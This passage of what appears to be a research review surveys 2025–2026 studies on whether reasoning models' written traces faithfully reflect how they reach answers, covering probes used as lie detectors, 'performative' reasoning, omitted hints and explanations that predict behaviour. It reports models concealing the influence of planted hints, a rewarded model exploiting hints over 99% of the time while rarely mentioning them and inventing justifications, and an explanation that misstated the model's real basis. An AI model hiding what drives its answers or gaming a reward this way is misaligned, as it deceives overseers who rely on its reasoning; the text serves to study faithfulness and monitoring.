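H is zero if one answer has all the probability, and 0.69 if two answers have half each. A simple classifier used H and similar signals to decide which questions the model should answer immediately. This saved 30–47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. Accuracy changed by no more than about one point, but that is about half of what reasoning had gained on the main test set.

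The choice of questions limits what this finding shows about forecasting strategies. One question asks which stadium will host the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. Base rates and decomposition help little with that question, whereas the central bank question depends on them. An early answer also does not show that a written strategy was added afterwards. The team looked for the final answer and its chance of being right, not for an intermediate result such as a base rate, so the network could have used a strategy internally before the trace described it.

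Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether traces show which evidence matters. They removed one news article at a time from the smaller model's prompt and found 460 cases in which the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the wording of the trace changed no more than it does between repeated runs. The article may have had a hidden influence in these cases, but a trace can also keep nearly all its wording and still change the one number that matters, and averages over three runs can move by 5 points through chance. When the team instead added a misleading article, the model adopted its claim and openly cited it on 81.2% of questions, and adopted the claim without mentioning the article on only 2.5%.

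Probe readings correlated with the stated probability much more strongly than the wording did (0.57 against 0.22), and the team describes the probes as lie detectors. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because only the 0.57 includes the added articles. The probe also estimates the chance that the answer is right, which is what the stated probability is supposed to express, so the probe reading and the stated probability can correlate even if the trace hides nothing.

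### Easy and hard questions

How early a model settles on an answer depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice from part of its trace: a probe, a forced answer, and a second language model that read only the text. They call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were undecided.

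They measured this by how much faster the text reader's accuracy rose over the trace than the probe's. This gap is large when the probe is accurate from the start and the text reader becomes accurate only later. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, a broad set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, and 0.012 on the harder GPQA Diamond. The benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS-120B, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

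In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 answers a question about what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence is above 90% from the start, yet the model writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. In another trace, about a line of Python code, the model first favours the answer for Python 2. After it notes that the question specifies Python 3, both the text and the probe's prediction change.

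Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were about half as common per step in traces where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout (0.020 against 0.045). Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such moves are genuine. The difference shows that models write them more often when unsure, but questions with high confidence throughout are also easier. A closer test is whether the moves coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, and those results were mixed. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow such changes, while GPT-OSS's moves tended to come before them. These patterns also varied with the size of the time window.

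Tests that change the written reasoning also suggest that models rely on it more when they can't easily get the answer without it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted numerical errors carried through to the answer about 16 times as often on multistep arithmetic (64.5%) as on school word problems.

### When the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three reasoning models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. In most traces, a single sentence produced the largest jump in confidence, and the model then kept its answer. On average, the jump came around the middle of the trace. Its position depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, which seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*. But Scalena and colleagues had removed every trace where the model was right without reasoning, which excluded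 many of the easy questions on which early commitment is most likely.

The timing differs on other tasks. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents typically settled on an action halfway through the trace, or later in longer traces. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) studied search problems, where answers became more certain over much of the trace. When models had to give only the answer, the share of valid solutions fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that in written-out arithmetic, forced answers became reliably correct only near the end.

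| Task | Point at which the answer settles |
|---|---|
| Short-answer forecasting | Often before the trace (56–67% of forced answers match) |
| Mathematics, science and logic, Gemma 4 | 13–23% of the trace |
| The same tasks, gpt-oss-20b | 43–68% |
| Agents' choice of action | 32% in the shortest traces, 60% in the longest |
| Search problems | 40–80% |
| Written-out arithmetic | Near the end |

The studies define "settled" differently, so only the broad order of their results is meaningful. That order is consistent with models relying more on their written reasoning when a task needs many dependent steps.

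Scalena and colleagues found frequent hedging and rechecking after that point, which looks like verification, although the answer stayed the same. When they changed 20% of the numbers in the later text, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of cases, compared with 61% when they changed numbers in the earlier text. The two tests weren't equivalent, because the first left the earlier reasoning intact while the second removed the later text. With half of the later numbers changed, the model kept its answer in only 72% of cases, so that text can still affect the answer. As with the "decorative" checks, the rechecking may matter more in traces that contain an error.

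### A step-by-step measure

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal and written answers of nine models after each reasoning step, on seven benchmarks. The team counted a model as committed when its activations gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text. Internal commitment and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the internal probability hardly changed during the step, which the team interprets as the model continuing to write after its answer is settled.

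Both parts of the measure are crude. It tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. The text check looks for the answer's wording, which can appear in a list of options long before the model chooses that answer.

The team then cut traces at steps of this kind and had the models answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, which they take as evidence that the later text wasn't needed. But if the model would already answer correctly at many of these steps, cutting there would give higher accuracy than a random cut whatever the later text contributed. Their replacement test is more convincing. Swapping the text of these steps for other text left accuracy almost unchanged, while swapping neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

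Lower agreement between a model's internal and written answers tended to go with a larger benefit from writing out the reasoning (a correlation of −0.42), though this depended heavily on one set of planning problems. On those problems, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output was right 98.3% of the time, yet its internal and written answers agreed on only a third of the steps.

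### Hints that traces leave out

Researchers had earlier tested faithfulness by planting something that could influence the answer and checking whether the trace mentioned it. In 2025, Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training Claude on harder problems with rewards for correct answers made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another.

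Later studies found that how often models acknowledge a hint depends on the hint and on the labelling method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude Sonnet judged that models acknowledged hints that referred to their own previous answer 35.5% of the time, and hints involving unethical access to information 79.4% of the time. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, Claude Sonnet's labels gave 53.9%, while another labelling method gave 97.3%. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models and found that all of them acknowledged a preference less often when it came from a tool's output than when the user stated it.

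Hint experiments show that traces omit causes of a model's answer, but they don't show that the model didn't use the strategies it wrote down. For example, a model may eliminate two options by reasoning and use the hint to choose between the others. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* recommends treating a trace more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a narrative of the model's thinking. On that view, a trace can omit an influence on the answer and still contain work that the model needs.

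### Explanations that predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The measure is:

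Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observers' accuracy from 70% to 76%, it closes 20% of the gap to perfect accuracy (0.06 / 0.30). The actual gains on this measure ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the team reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations. This is good evidence that a model's stated reasons contain information about its behaviour.

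But much of that information isn't specific to the model. When the team substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, observers still got 88–95% of the gain. A model's own explanation was better by a small but consistent 1.7 to 4.3 points. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found even less self-knowledge in models' general descriptions of how they behave. A model's answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself did.

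In about 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled every observer into making the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were reversed.

An explanation can also predict behaviour without describing the computation behind it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that largely separate internal patterns control what models report about their appetite for risk and how much risk they take. Agreement between a model's reports and its behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the same mechanism produces both.

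### Rewarding a strategy's appearance

A written strategy can predict accuracy even when the model didn't use it. Suppose a model finds a prediction market's price for half of its questions, adopts that price as its forecast, and then writes a base-rate calculation that gives the same number. For the other half, it finds no price and writes no calculation. Its mean Brier score is 0.12 with the calculation and 0.18 without it, so readers are right to trust the forecasts with calculations more, even though the calculations didn't contribute to them.

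Rewarding the calculation could have the same result as rewarding confident closing sentences. The model could add a calculation to every forecast without changing the mean score of 0.15. The presence of a calculation would then no longer help predict which forecasts are accurate. A reward could also make a faithful report unreliable, because writing "I checked the sum" is easier than checking it. There is a direct reason to expect more of the text to help only when the model uses it to work out the answer.

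Li, Yang and colleagues warn that reward systems that grade each step may favour fluent text written after the answer is settled. Grading only the answer doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched planted hints. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tests they mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases. They often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right.

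Mayne and colleagues suggest rewarding explanations for how well they help others predict the model's behavior. Adding a base rate to every forecast would then be rewarded only if it helped an observer predict the model's other forecasts. But a model can be predictably wrong, so this reward would encourage informative explanations without necessarily improving accuracy.
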